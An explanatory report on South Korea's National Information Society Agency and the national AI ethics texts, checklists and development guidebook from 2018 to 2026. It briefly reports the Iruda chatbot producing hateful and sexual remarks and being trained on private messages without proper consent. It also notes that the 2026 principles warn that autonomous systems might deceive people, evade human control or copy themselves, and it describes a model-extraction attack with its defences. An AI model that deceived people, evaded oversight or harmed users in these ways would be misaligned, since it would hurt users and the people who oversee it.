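# Korea's National Information Society Agency and the national AI ethics standards

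## What is the National Information Society Agency, and who writes Korea's AI ethics documents?

The National Information Society Agency (NIA, 한국지능정보사회진흥원) is a South Korean public body for digital and AI policy. It is based in Daegu and works under the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which enforces the AI Basic Act, Korea's framework law on AI. NIA prepares and releases data for training AI, helps public institutions use AI, runs programmes for people who have trouble with digital services, and does policy research for the government.

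Since 2018 Korean public bodies have also issued a series of documents on AI ethics. NIA co-wrote the earliest, a set of guidelines from 2018, but it did not write the best-known ones. MSIT and the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a separate state policy institute, wrote the "Human-Centered AI Ethics Standards" of 23 December 2020 (the 2020 Ethics Standards). They also wrote the self-checklist, a list of questions that organisations use to check themselves against those standards. The development guidebook for trustworthy AI comes from MSIT and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body.

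### Two agencies that became one

NIA grew out of two older organisations, both covered in *History*, a chronology on its English website. The government set up the first, the National Computerization Agency (한국전산원), in 1987 to build computer networks for the state. The agency produced the first master plan for a national computer network in 1989, opened a high-speed national network in 2000 and took charge of the e-government project in 2004. The other organisation began in 1984 as a training centre for information technology and soon began serving the general public. It ran computer classes in rural areas from 1988, gave ICT education to ten million people by 2000, and opened a counselling centre for internet addiction in 2002. In 2003 it became the Korea Agency for Digital Opportunity and Promotion.

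The two merged in 2009, which is why the present agency both looks after government networks and teaches older people to use smartphones.

The names are harder to follow than the organisations because the Korean name changed more often than the English one. In 2006 the National Computerization Agency was renamed 한국정보사회진흥원, in English the National Information Society Agency. The Korean name became 한국정보화진흥원 after the merger and 한국지능정보사회진흥원, which adds the word "intelligent", in December 2020. The English name stayed the same through both changes. VIAF's *한국전산원*, an international library record, links the first three Korean names. 한국정보화진흥원's *2021 Cloud Flagship Project Demand Survey* (2020), a notice of 26 November 2020 asking public bodies which fields a cloud computing project should cover, still has the old name a few weeks before the change. NIA's own chronology lists the "establishment"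 of the National Information Society Agency under 2009 and its "launch" under 2021, but both entries concern the same body.

KISDI is a separate organisation from NIA, although some online reference pages give it as a former name of NIA. KISDI opened in 1985, two years before the National Computerization Agency, and both KISDI and NIA still exist.

### Legal basis and the tie to the ministry

NIA describes itself as "a statutory agency under the Ministry of Science and ICT", which means that it was established by an act of parliament. The act that serves as its legal basis has changed several times. The ASEAN-ROK Fund's short profile, *National Information Society Agency (NIA)*, traces the agency's founding in 1987 to Article 10 of the Framework Act on Informatization Promotion, but that Act probably became the legal basis later. The Ministry of Information and Communication's *전산망보급 확장과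 이용촉진에 관한 법률 개정 추진* shows that in 1998 the ministry, then responsible for the agency, was still drafting the amendment that would move the founding clause into that Act. Until then, the clause was in a May 1986 law on the spread and use of computer networks.

NIA's current legal basis is the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (Act No. 17344; Ministry of Science and ICT, 2020), promulgated on 9 June 2020. Article 12 provides for the agency's establishment. Article 14 of the predecessor law, the Framework Act on National Informatization, did the same, according to the English edition by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI). Other articles of the 2020 Act cover much of NIA's daily work: public-sector informatization, the distribution of data, the digital divide, and "overdependence" on digital services, the current official term for what the counselling centre of 2002 treated.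 Article 62 concerns ethics for the "intelligent information society".

The ASEAN-ROK Fund places NIA under both the Ministry of the Interior and Safety and MSIT. This fits the agency's work on digital government, in which the interior ministry has a large role, but MSIT is responsible for the agency's founding statute. NIA is also accountable to the National Assembly's committee for science, ICT and broadcasting.

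### What the agency does

NIA's president, Kim Hyeong-cheol, outlined current work to that committee on 15 October 2026, according to Lee's *NIA "공공 AI 전환 본격화…행정·대국민 서비스 혁신* (2026). Kim put the use of AI in the public sector first, both in officials' own work and in services to citizens. MLex's *South Korea creates support center to spur public-sector AI adoption* (2025) reports that NIA had already opened a support centre for this in August 2025, in response to fast-growing demand from public institutions. The work continues NIA's long involvement in e-government. Korea came first in the UN's e-government survey in 2010, 2012 and 2014, and in a World Bank ranking in 2022. NIA lists these results in its own history, though they measure the country and not the agency.

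NIA's second large field of work is data for training AI. In 2020 it became one of the bodies responsible for the Digital New Deal, a public investment programme whose central AI project, the "data dam", aimed to build 1,300 training datasets by 2025. In 2021 the agency released 480 million items of training data. More recently it has supplied data to the national project to build Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other AI services. In April 2026 NIA, MSIT and the Korea Data Agency invited companies and institutions to provide data for the competing teams to share, through MSIT's *독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 프로젝트 공동활용 데이터 지원사업(1차) 공고문(재공고)* (2026).

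NIA's digital inclusion work comes from the 2009 merger. The information culture centre started a "month of information culture" in 1988, held every June, and NIA still marks it. On 23 June 2026, during the thirty-ninth such month, the agency held a forum on digital inclusion. The forum is a network of experts from government and the private sector that Kim chairs jointly with a visiting professor at the university KAIST, according to *한국지능정보원, 제39회 정보문화의 달 기념식과 연계 ‘2026년 디지털포용 포럼’ 개최* (Kim Dae-won, 2026). NIA is also working to improve access for older and disabled people under the new Digital Inclusion Act.

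Policy research is a smaller part of NIA's work than these, but it matters most for AI governance. In April 2024 NIA's then president, Hwang Jong-seong, named making AI rules and policies as one of three strategic priorities, the Asia Business Daily reported. He assigned a quarter of that year's 686.9 billion won budget, about 172 billion won, to AI projects of all kinds. *NIA, 인간 중심 'AI 기본사회' 구현한다…법·제도 과제 논의* (Han, 2026) describes a discussion the agency held in Seoul in July 2026 on how the law should protect people's rights as AI spreads through medicine, education and work. NIA now also houses the AI Policy Center, which the AI Basic Act provides for.

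### KISDI and TTA

KISDI (정보통신정책연구원) is a research institute for policy on telecommunications, broadcasting and the digital economy. It belongs to a council of state research institutes under the Prime Minister's office, so it is not one of MSIT's own agencies, although it does a lot of work for the ministry. KISDI produces studies and policy drafts, while NIA also runs programmes and infrastructure.

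TTA (한국정보통신기술협회) develops Korea's technical standards for information and communication technology, and tests and certifies products against them. It represents Korean industry in international standards work, including the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks. Writing a guide that turns "trustworthy AI" into technical requirements is close to its usual work.

### The division of labour of May 2021

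The government assigned responsibilities on 13 May 2021 in the joint ministries' *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안)* (2021), a strategy for realising trustworthy AI. MSIT and KISDI had issued a set of principles, the 2020 Ethics Standards, five months earlier, but the ministries complained that too few people knew about AI ethics and that practical means of applying it were lacking.

In December 2020 the start-up Scatter Lab released a chatbot, Iruda. It withdrew the bot about a month later, after Iruda produced hateful remarks about sexual minorities and critics questioned the use of personal data in its training. Because Scatter Lab was a well-funded specialist firm, the ministries took the case as a sign that small companies could not be expected to develop and follow ethical rules without help. They also cited an index by the consultancy Oxford Insights, in which Korea ranked seventh of 194 countries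 for its government's general readiness for AI but only 21st of 34 for responsible use.

The plan had technical, legal and ethical strands, and its last page is a chart showing how the work is divided among the bodies around MSIT.

KISDI, which received the ethical strand, was to devise ways to put AI ethics into practice, write checklists for different groups and support ethics education. The ministries wanted a checklist for researchers and developers in 2021 and others for service providers and users in 2022, all based on the 2020 Ethics Standards.

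On the technical side, TTA and an industry group, the Intelligent Information Industry Association, were responsible for a framework for building trustworthy AI and a voluntary private certification scheme. The framework was to cover a product's whole life, starting with a guidebook for developers, then a procedure for verifying that they had followed it, and finally a certificate. The ministries chose to start with private certification because the market was young and products differed widely, but they left open the possibility of a government certificate in fields such as medicine and transport.

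NIA's column listed two legal tasks, defining the categories of high-risk AI and supporting the revision of individual laws through a legal reform group. The first was more important because the planned duties depended on it. The ministries planned to require providers to tell users in advance that a service relied on high-risk AI. They left the more contentious questions for longer study: whether users should be able to refuse such a service, demand an explanation or contest a result. NIA had only a supporting role in the second task because MSIT, the Fair Trade Commission and the Korea Communications Commission were responsible for the four legal reforms in the strategy.

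The other two bodies on the chart are the Software Policy & Research Institute, which was to survey policy and industry, and the Institute of Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation, which was to handle research and development.

The published documents match the division of work planned in the chart. MSIT and KISDI produced the self-checklist, and MSIT and TTA produced the development guidebook. NIA's work led towards legislation. The ministries had left open whether to amend existing laws or propose a new one, and Korea eventually passed a new one, the AI Basic Act, Act No. 20676 of the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025). The Act uses the term "high-impact AI" for the systems that the strategy had called high-risk. It took effect on 22 January 2026, as Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had said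 it would, amid calls to begin debating amendments at once.

### Who issued what

The table covers the main documents from 2018 to 2026. Only the AI Basic Act imposes legal duties on companies.

| Document | Date | Issuing bodies | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics guidelines with the four PACT principles (publicness, accountability, controllability, transparency) | 2018 | NIA as co-author | Non-binding |
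| 2020 Ethics Standards | 23 December 2020 | MSIT and KISDI | Non-binding |
| Trustworthy AI strategy | 13 May 2021 | Joint ministries | Government plan |
| Self-checklist | First edition 2022 | MSIT and KISDI | Voluntary |
| Development guidebook | First edition 2022 | MSIT and TTA | Voluntary |
| AI Basic Act | Promulgated 21 January 2025, in force 22 January 2026 | National Assembly; MSIT enforces it | Binding |
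| "Republic of Korea AI Ethics Principles" (2026 Ethics Principles) | 21 August 2026 | Korean government | Non-binding |

Readers can easily credit NIA with the rest by mistake. The English names "National Information Society Agency" and "Korea Information Society Development Institute" are easy to confuse for anyone who does not know the two bodies, though their Korean names are quite distinct. NIA did co-write the 2018 guidelines, so a reader who knows that text may assume that the agency also wrote its successors. MSIT added to the confusion in 2025 by publishing the draft decree, notices and guidelines for the AI Basic Act on NIA's website. A document on that website may well be the ministry's own, so the title page is a safer guide to authorship.

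## What do the ethics texts of 2018, 2020 and 2026 ask for?

The Korean government has issued three general ethics texts for AI since 2018, all of them voluntary. The 2018 guidelines give separate duties to developers, providers and users. The 2020 Ethics Standards set ten requirements for everyone. The 2026 Ethics Principles again separate duties by role and cover newer problems, such as people relying too heavily on AI.

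### The 2018 guidelines and the PACT principles

In December 2016 a group of ministries led by MSIT published a plan for an "intelligent information society", whose main tasks included setting up an ethical framework for AI and related technologies. MSIT, NIA and the Information Culture Forum followed this up in 2018 with ethics guidelines and a charter. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), a history of Korean AI governance, calls the four PACT principles in the guidelines Korea's first official AI-related ethics principles.

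Publicness means that all of humanity should share the technology's benefits. Accountability means that everyone in society carries some responsibility, and that it must be clear who is responsible for what. Controllability means that people can manage AI safely and restrain it when necessary. Transparency means that the people who make, sell and use a highly intelligent system have to share what they know about it, because outsiders cannot easily judge how it works.

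An ethics subcommittee of the forum drafted the guidelines. The table is based on a January 2019 summary of the draft in *기업윤리 브리프스*, a government newsletter on business ethics.

| Principle | Developers | Providers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicness | Keep discriminatory elements out of the technology and make it accessible to vulnerable people | Supply products that serve the public interest | Help to improve products for the public good and follow rules of consumer conduct |
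| Accountability | Share responsibility for the whole process, from development to use, and for its results | Share responsibility for social harm and set rules for compensation after accidents | Know their ethical responsibility for the results of use and follow instructions |
| Controllability | Review exceptional situations and build in technical controls | Identify risks in distribution, verify safety and set up controls | Learn how to use the product |
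| Transparency | Share necessary data in an emergency and develop no technology for concealment | Tell users about risks and give them training and manuals | Know that they can demand an explanation, and share information about faults and side effects |

Some of these duties are specific, such as the rules for compensation and the ban on concealment. Users' duties are mostly to read the instructions and report problems.

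The newsletter drew on a 2017 article by Kim Myung-joo, an information security scholar at Seoul Women's University. In *Seoul PACT* (2019), Kim later explained the reasoning behind a scheme with the same four principles and three roles. Kim objected that most other AI ethics codes concentrated on developers and started from so many principles that an organisation could hardly work out which rules applied to it. *Seoul PACT* therefore has only four principles, with 38 guidelines under them, each for one or more of the three roles. An organisation with several roles combines the guidelines for each. Kim tried this out by deriving a full set of guidelines for the Korean government as a provider of AI-based e-government services to its citizens.

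A KISDI report of October 2018 found that the official guidelines and charter of that year had got no further than general norms, according to the Center for Research Ethics Information's *'인공지능(AI) 윤리 가이드라인'의 중요성과 국가별 대응 현황*. The report called for work on particular uses of AI and examined four itself: self-driving cars, medical AI, automated investment advice and autonomous weapons. The 2020 Ethics Standards, which KISDI then wrote with MSIT, also consisted of general norms.

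According to Park and colleagues, Article 62(1) of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, NIA's current legal basis, contains the substance of the PACT principles.

### The 2020 Ethics Standards

In its national AI strategy of December 2019, the government promised ethics standards in line with those of the OECD, whose expert group on AI principles Korea had chaired. The Ministry of Science and ICT formed a research group of AI and ethics experts in April 2020, according to its press release *사람이 중심이 되는 「인공지능(AI) 윤리기준」 마련* (2020), which contains the full standards. The group compared Korean and foreign principles, related them to moral philosophy and wrote a draft. The ministry then spent three months collecting the views of academics, companies and civic groups.

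The public had much less time, with less than four weeks between the draft and the final standards. MSIT published the draft on 27 November and held a hearing on 7 December. Citizens could also email comments to a KISDI address, The Asia Business Daily reported. The ministry presented the final standards to the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution on 23 December.

The standards name "humanity" as their highest value and set three principles under it:

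- **Human dignity.** No machine can replace the value of a human being. AI should be safe and robust, and should not harm people's lives or their mental or physical health.
- **The common good of society.** AI should serve the well-being of as many people as possible and remain accessible to vulnerable groups.
- **Purposiveness of technology.** AI is a tool for human life, so people should develop and use it for that purpose and by ethical means.

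The ten requirements are meant to put these principles into practice:

1. **Human rights:** respect the rights in international human rights law and do not infringe people's freedoms.
2. **Privacy:** protect it at every stage and try to minimise the misuse of personal information.
3. **Diversity:** reflect the range of users, minimise bias by traits such as sex, age, disability, region, race and religion, and try to spread the benefits evenly.
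4. **No harm:** do not use AI to hurt people, directly or indirectly, and try to prepare for its risks.
5. **Publicness:** use AI for the public interest as well as for individual happiness, and educate people about its good and bad effects.
6. **Solidarity:** maintain good relations between groups, consider future generations, give different parties a fair chance to take part and try to cooperate internationally.
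7. **Data management:** use data only for its intended purpose, and manage its quality and risks so as to minimise bias.
8. **Accountability:** make clear how responsibility is divided between designers and developers, service providers and users.
9. **Safety:** try to prevent risks, and try to give users a way to control the system when it makes an obvious error or violates someone's rights.
10. **Transparency:** try to make AI as open and explainable as the situation requires, and tell people in advance that a product uses AI and what risks it may carry.

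Many of these requirements call only for an effort, including both safety requirements, one of which is for user control. The transparency requirement to give advance notice has no such qualification.

#### A moral norm, not a rule

MSIT described the standards as a moral and self-regulatory norm, not a binding law or guideline. The standards were meant to avoid constraining AI research and industrial growth or unfairly burdening companies pursuing legitimate profits. Park and colleagues find the principles fairly conventional by international comparison. They see the explicit concern for industry as distinctive and call it a "promote-first, regulate-later approach".

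Civic groups wanted more than this. In November 2020 the Consumers Union of Korea published its own bill of rights for the age of AI, and one of its eight principles was relief for people who suffer damage. The standards adopted a month later cover preventing harm and assigning responsibility, but not compensation. In May 2021, 120 organisations jointly called for laws to protect human rights, safety and democracy in the use of AI.

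#### No order of priority

The ministry recognised that the principles and requirements could conflict. It did not rank them, because the right solution would depend on the case. It recommended that the people affected look for a compromise through continued discussion.

Suppose an employer uses AI to rank job applicants, and a rejected applicant asks why. The software compared applicants with the records of past employees, so the most informative answer would show which employees the applicant resembled and how they performed. In a small firm, the applicant might recognise those employees even without names. Transparency favours giving this answer, while privacy and data management count against it. The employer could list only the general factors, show anonymised cases or let an independent auditor inspect the records. It could claim to follow the standards in each case, because they don't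 specify how much explanation is enough or who decides. The employer will usually decide, and it may have its own reasons for disclosing little.

Transparency may also be at a disadvantage because it is the only one of the ten requirements that comes with a reminder to consider conflicts with other principles.

#### No thinking machines

An appendix explains that the standards treat AI as a means to human ends and not as an independent person. The ministry added that this was not meant to endorse human selfishness or putting the human species above everything else. The standards also do not presuppose "strong AI", meaning a system that is sentient, self-aware and able to think and act for itself. Responsibility can therefore fall only on people and organisations, so a company could not use the standards to argue that its system was to blame.

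### The 2026 Ethics Principles

The 2026 text is based on Article 27 of the AI Basic Act, which provides for national AI ethics principles. The 2020 Ethics Standards had no such legal basis. The 2026 text is still not binding, and its introduction describes it as a voluntary norm that does not replace any law.

MSIT and KISDI began work in December 2025 and reviewed Korean and foreign examples until April. They also set up an expert advisory panel, which first met on 13 March, according to Digital Today's *Science ministry launches advisory panel to draft AI ethics principles*. They opened a first draft to public comment from 29 May to 8 July and held a public debate on a revised draft on 14 August. Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026) reports that they collected 153 opinions. A meeting of science and technology ministers approved the final text, dated 21 August,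 and MSIT announced it on 24 August.

The Asia Business Daily's *Draft of National AI Ethics Principles Unveiled* lists only six principles in the May version of the draft, and accountability is not one of them. By the August debate, accountability and reliability had been added as principles, and "human autonomy" had become "human-centredness". Sustainability, previously a principle, had replaced "technological trustworthiness" as one of the three values.

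The final three values are human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity. The seven principles apply to every "AI actor", a term that covers anyone involved in the life of an AI system:

1. **Human-centredness:** use AI to support people's judgement, define its role, allow for human intervention where necessary and guard against overreliance.
2. **Privacy protection:** do not use AI for unjustified surveillance, process personal data only as far as a set purpose requires, and respect people's control over their own data.
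3. **Fairness and inclusiveness:** try to prevent bias, widen access and let everyone with a stake in AI take part in discussions about it.
4. **Accountability:** know one's own role, establish who is responsible when something goes wrong and make sure that victims obtain a real remedy. Those with more power carry more responsibility.
5. **Safety:** prevent harm to life, health and property, match safeguards to the level of risk, and prepare for misuse, attacks and the manipulation of public opinion.
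6. **Reliability:** set a minimum level of performance for the intended use, keep the system within its permitted authority and go on checking it.
7. **Transparency:** tell people that AI was used, how far and with what limits, and try to share its decision criteria and level of risk.

An annex divides the work under each principle between providers, users, and government and society. The 2018 guidelines had a similar layout, but "providers" now include developers. Users already had duties under all four PACT principles, although Money Today presents their responsibility as a notable feature of the new text. The category of "affected persons" is newer. It covers people whose safety, rights or opportunities depend on a system they may never use, such as the job applicant in the earlier example.

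#### What changed from 2020

| 2020 Ethics Standards | 2026 Ethics Principles |
|---|---|
| Human dignity | Kept, as a value |
| Common good of society | Kept, as a value |
| Purposiveness of technology | Dropped as a heading; the sustainability of humanity takes its place |
| Human rights | No longer a separate item; now part of human dignity |
| Privacy | Kept, with new demands on surveillance and control over one's data |
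| Diversity | Now part of fairness and inclusiveness |
| No harm | Now part of safety |
| Publicness | Now part of the common good |
| Solidarity | Split: future generations under sustainability, participation under fairness and inclusiveness |
| Data management | Split between privacy and fairness |
| Accountability | Kept, with new demands for remedies and for more responsibility from the powerful |
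| Safety | Kept and extended to risks for society as a whole; human control moves to human-centredness |
| Transparency | Kept, with a new demand to share the level of risk |
| No equivalent | Human-centredness, especially the warning against overreliance |
| No equivalent | Reliability, with minimum performance and limits on a system's authority |

Much of this rearranges earlier material. The main additions are remedies, reliability and overreliance, which fit the ministry's explanation that generative AI and AI agents had changed how people use the technology. The appendix on strong AI is gone, and the notes on safety instead mention that more autonomous systems might deceive people, evade human control or copy themselves. The 2020 Ethics Standards contain nothing comparable.

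The government again declined to rank the principles, but the annex gives some guidance on conflicts over transparency: the more seriously a decision affects someone, the more that person needs an explanation good enough to object or ask for a review. But providers should also consider personal data, security, trade secrets and intellectual property. The rejected applicant would therefore have a better claim to an explanation than in 2020, while the employer could withhold part of it by citing trade secrets as well as privacy.

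#### Does it replace the 2020 text, and did NIA take part?

The 2026 text contains no clause that repeals the 2020 Ethics Standards. Press accounts differ on how the two texts are related. Jeong Hyeon-jeong (2026), in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정*, writes that the new principles "succeed" the old standards, while Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* (2026) calls them a revision. The 2020 text was never binding, so the law did not require its repeal.

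In practice, the new principles take over as the national reference. Digital Today reported in May that ministries and sectors had issued so many guidelines that it was no longer clear how the guidelines related to one another. Under the 2026 text, each field's ethics standards and guidelines are to build on the national principles.

NIA had no visible part in the drafting. MSIT and KISDI ran the review, the advisory panel and the public debate. The title page lists only 관계부처 합동 ("joint ministries") as the issuer.

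### The dispute over voluntary principles

Two critics of the 2026 text, both interviewed by Lee Gyu-lee (2026) for *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, disagree about what is wrong with it. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI and data policy at Gachon University, sees it as a declaration of values that is good to follow but has no sanctions for those who do not. Choi wanted industries and companies to write more concrete codes for their own services, but did not conclude that the principles should become law. An unnamed industry official thought the text would change little because companies already had to do most of what is in it.

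Civic groups were more concerned about people harmed by AI. Kim Mi-jeong (2026) reported in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 초안 공개* that, at the debate on 14 August, Lee Ji-eun of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy called for an approach based on human rights. Lee said people affected by AI should know that it is being used, have a say in decisions and be able to object when it harms them, and that companies should have independent internal audits of its social effects. Hong Yun-hui, who heads the disability organisation Muui, welcomed the stronger view of disabled people as citizens with rights, but feared that "inclusiveness" could sound like a favour to minorities and preferred "accessibility".

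The final text, dated a week later, keeps the word "inclusiveness". It meets part of Lee's demand. Under it, providers should set up procedures for victims to seek a remedy, and people seriously affected by a decision should be able to request an explanation. But the text has no means of enforcing this, so someone whose provider refuses still has to rely on other laws.

Kim Kyung-hoon, AI safety lead at Kakao, the company behind Korea's leading messaging app, welcomed a national standard but warned against including the disclosure of training data while lawmakers were still debating the issue. Even a voluntary principle, Kim said, could influence the law. The final annex still calls on providers to give the source of copyrighted material they use in training and to explain how they use it.

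The government responds that the principles are meant to be soft. Lee Jin-su, MSIT's director general for AI policy, contrasted them with the "hard norms" of law, and another ministry official argued that if companies follow them well, further regulation will be unnecessary. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, added that faster innovation and safe AI are compatible.

The record since 2018 gives this argument only limited support. Naver, SK Telecom and LG all published AI principles after the 2020 Ethics Standards, and Park and colleagues see the similarities between company rules and official guidance as a sign of government influence. But Kakao and Samsung had published their principles by 2019, and both companies and ministries could draw on the same international models.

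The Iruda case is less favourable to self-regulation. Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on users' private messages without proper consent, which would have breached the privacy and data management requirements of the 2020 Ethics Standards. But the data protection authority used the Personal Information Protection Act to fine the company in April 2021 and order it to correct its practices. Scatter Lab announced its own new ethics principles in early 2022, after the penalty.

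The government and its critics are closer on the lack of detail. Kim Hyun-ju of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association said that companies mostly ask whether their service is covered and how the rules affect it, and that small firms have no staff for AI ethics. Kim asked for a detailed guide and an online advice service. MSIT has promised a guide with worked cases for the second half of 2026, along with self-checklists for different sectors and teaching materials.

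## How do the self-checklist and the development guides turn principles into checks?

MSIT and KISDI's self-checklist is for people who plan and run AI services, and MSIT and TTA's development guidebook is for the engineers who build them. Both turn the 2020 Ethics Standards into questions that an organisation answers for itself.

### The self-checklist

KISDI and TTA presented drafts of the two documents at a public seminar in Seoul on 23 November 2021, six months after the trustworthy AI strategy called for them. According to Jo's *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability*, the panel on the self-checklist included representatives of a start-up association and a consumer group, a lawyer, and Kim Myung-joo, who wrote *Seoul PACT*. The first edition followed in 2022.

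The self-checklist breaks down the three principles and ten requirements of the 2020 Ethics Standards into items that planners and managers can go through while planning a product, when a firm can still change what it builds or which data it uses without much expense. In 2023 KISDI described the self-checklist as a tool for operators as well, so a firm can also use it on a service that is already running.

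Two other Korean checklists have similar names. The privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, issued the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Personal Information Protection Self-Checklist* (2021), which deals mainly with personal data and contains legal duties as well as advice. The industry ministry's standards agency issued the other in 2023. *Korea issues first AI ethics checklist* (Lee, 2023) describes it as the country's first national standard on the ethical use of AI.

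### Versions for particular products

A general list cannot cover the specific ways each kind of product will fail. MSIT therefore asked companies to help write narrower lists through the AI Ethics Policy Forum, a group of thirty experts it launched in February 2022.

Scatter Lab, whose chatbot Iruda had caused the scandal of January 2021, was the first company to do so. According to Cha's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum*, the company presented a draft ethics checklist for chatbots on 8 June 2022, while a second version of Iruda was in pilot operation. The final draft was ready for the forum's next meeting, on 26 August. At that meeting, Wrtn Technologies, which makes a writing assistant, presented a draft checklist for writing tools.

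Alchera, which develops image recognition systems, instead brought the results of a technical reliability test of its wildfire detector, according to Cha in *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'*. MSIT planned to use the companies' work to publish candidate checklists that other firms could adopt for chatbots, crisis detection and writing.

Letting companies write the first drafts makes use of their expertise, and few people knew more than Scatter Lab about how a chatbot can go wrong. But it also lets a company choose the questions by which others will judge it. The forum's experts could correct for that only if they were willing to add questions the company would rather not answer.

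The sector checklists that MSIT has promised under the 2026 Ethics Principles will also need questions on overreliance.

### The development guidebook

The guidebook's draft first edition, the Ministry of Science and ICT and TTA's *2022 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서(안)* (2022), starts from the criticism that documents like the 2020 Ethics Standards are too abstract for developers to use. According to TTA's English edition, developers need a list "sufficiently detailed for AI service developers to apply in the field". Small and medium-sized firms need it most, because their engineers have little time to devise requirements and tests of their own.

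TTA and the ministry first collected the properties that bodies such as the OECD, the European Commission and the international standards organisation ISO associate with trustworthy AI. After consulting Korean experts, they matched these properties with the ten requirements of 2020 and kept the four that engineers could address technically: diversity, accountability, safety and transparency.

The guidebook covers some of the content of the other six requirements in a different form. Privacy, for instance, appears among the risks a team should consider at the planning stage. But a firm that completes the whole guidebook still needs the self-checklist to check itself against the 2020 Ethics Standards.

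The guidebook's 14 technical requirements lead to 27 questions, which lead to 59 more detailed verification items. (The Korean introduction gives 16 requirements, but the list has 14, as does the English edition.) The order follows five stages in the life of an AI service, simplified from the six to eight common in the technical literature.

| Stage | What the requirements cover | Questions | Verification items |
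|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Managing risk over the whole life cycle | 2 | 2 |
| Data collection and processing | Information about the data, abnormal data, bias in training data | 8 | 18 |
| Model development | Open-source software, bias in the model, attacks, explanations, confidence values | 7 | 13 |
| System implementation | Bias from code and interfaces, a safe mode, explanations that users can follow | 5 | 14 |
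| Operation and monitoring | Tracing decisions and changes in data, telling users what the service is and does | 5 | 12 |

Data takes up almost a third of the verification items.

Each question and item has three boxes, for yes, no and not applicable. A team picks the questions and items that suit its product and working conditions, reads the guidance underneath and ticks a box. A form at the end of the requirements chapter lists the 27 questions together so that the team has a record of its answers. The form has no score, pass mark or space for evidence.

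Some items are easy to check. For example, anyone can open the service to answer the question, in translation, "Does the service make clear to users that they are interacting with AI?" Others are more open to interpretation. A single job advertisement might be enough to answer yes to "Have you made an effort to recruit a diverse range of data labellers?"

The guidance is often more useful than the checkboxes. It cites an experiment in which researchers sent 650 queries in 70 seconds to a machine learning model hosted by Amazon and built a close copy of it. To counter such attacks, it suggests limiting the number of queries or making the model's answers less precise. The guidance also covers confidence values, which show how far a user can rely on a result. A team first has to consider whether showing a value would help users or confuse them. A diagnostic system that shows one should divide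 the scale into bands and define what each band means. The team also needs a plan for low-confidence results, such as warning the people who run the service.

#### Sector editions and certification

By May 2023, TTA had gone on to produce guidebook editions for public services, medicine and self-driving vehicles, and it described their use at a meeting with the vice minister, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds Meeting to Ensure AI Ethics*.

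The joint ministries' 2021 strategy made the guidebook the first step towards voluntary certification, but some of the verification items suit that purpose better than others. An outside assessor can ask to see the instructions for labellers, the record of changes to the training data or the function that logs the system's decisions, but has much less to inspect for the items about "effort".

### One requirement from principle to box

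The guidebook turns the 2020 diversity requirement's call to minimise bias into several technical requirements. One of them, requirement 04, is to remove bias from training data, and it has four questions and ten verification items (E-11 to E-20). It would apply, for example, to the employer in the previous section, whose software ranks job applicants by comparing them with past employees.

- **Collection (E-11 to E-13).** People bring their own biases when they gather data, and so does equipment. If the employer also analyses video interviews, a single type of camera may record some faces too poorly for the software to treat them fairly. The team should set clear rules for collecting and reviewing data, use different kinds of devices and check the hardware for bias.
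- **Choice of features (E-14 to E-16).** A feature is a piece of information that the model uses, such as an applicant's years of experience. The team identifies "protected attributes", which should not influence the result, and leaves out features that could cause bias. It also has to check that it has not removed too much.
- **Labelling (E-17 to E-19).** Someone has to mark which past employees count as successful. If one manager does it alone, the model learns that manager's preferences. The remedies are written criteria and a wider range of labellers and reviewers.
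- **Sampling (E-20).** The team checks whether its data has the same make-up as the population it should represent. One method is to divide that population into groups and draw a sample from each.

This is far more concrete than "minimise bias", but it leaves the hardest decisions to the employer. Removing the column for sex does not help much if the model can infer sex from a career break or the name of a women's university. Removing those details as well may take out information about real experience. E-15 and E-16 conflict here, and the employer has to decide how much to remove.

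The guidebook also lets teams check only a sample if someone has already examined the data for bias, or if the model is too large for a full check to be realistic. The second exception matters more now than in 2022 because so many services run on very large models.

A model can amplify any bias that remains after the data is cleaned. Requirement 06 therefore covers techniques that developers can apply before, during or after training. One of its items calls for a numerical indicator of bias that the team keeps monitoring, but it does not set an acceptable value.

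### NIA's part: the training data

NIA is one of Korea's main suppliers of training data, so its work connects to these tools at the data stage. In February 2021 it published a guide to building AI training datasets (인공지능 학습용 데이터셋 구축 안내서), which the guidebook lists among its references.

Several of the guidebook's questions concern data that one organisation prepares and another uses, as with NIA's datasets. A developer who receives only the cleaned version cannot tell what the raw data looked like, so the supplier should describe the data before and after cleaning. The supplier should also explain where the data came from, how it was collected and processed, what the licence allows and which protected attributes it contains. Labellers need training and written instructions. The developer should check for outliers and wrong or missing labels, and record which version it used so that it can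 trace later faults to their source.

Good documentation helps with bias because it lets developers see which groups are missing from a dataset. It does less to protect privacy, since a dataset of private messages can be complete, accurate and well labelled even though the people who wrote them never agreed to their use.

### Iruda as a worked example

Scatter Lab's chatbot, which had the character of a woman in her twenties, caused a scandal over its hateful remarks and its training on private messages without proper consent. Its sexual conversations with some users added to the scandal. The privacy regulator fined the company in April 2021 for its use of the messages. The guidebook includes the case among four cautionary examples in its introduction and draws lessons from it about how companies obtain data and about bias in that data.

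Neither the self-checklist nor the guidebook existed when Scatter Lab built Iruda. What follows is an illustration of what their questions might have caught.

The self-checklist covers all ten requirements, so privacy and data management would have come up during planning. The guidebook would probably not have revealed the consent problem. Its closest question is whether the team records and manages the sources of its data. The only verification item under that question applies to open-source datasets alone, so a team with its own store of private messages could truthfully tick "not applicable".

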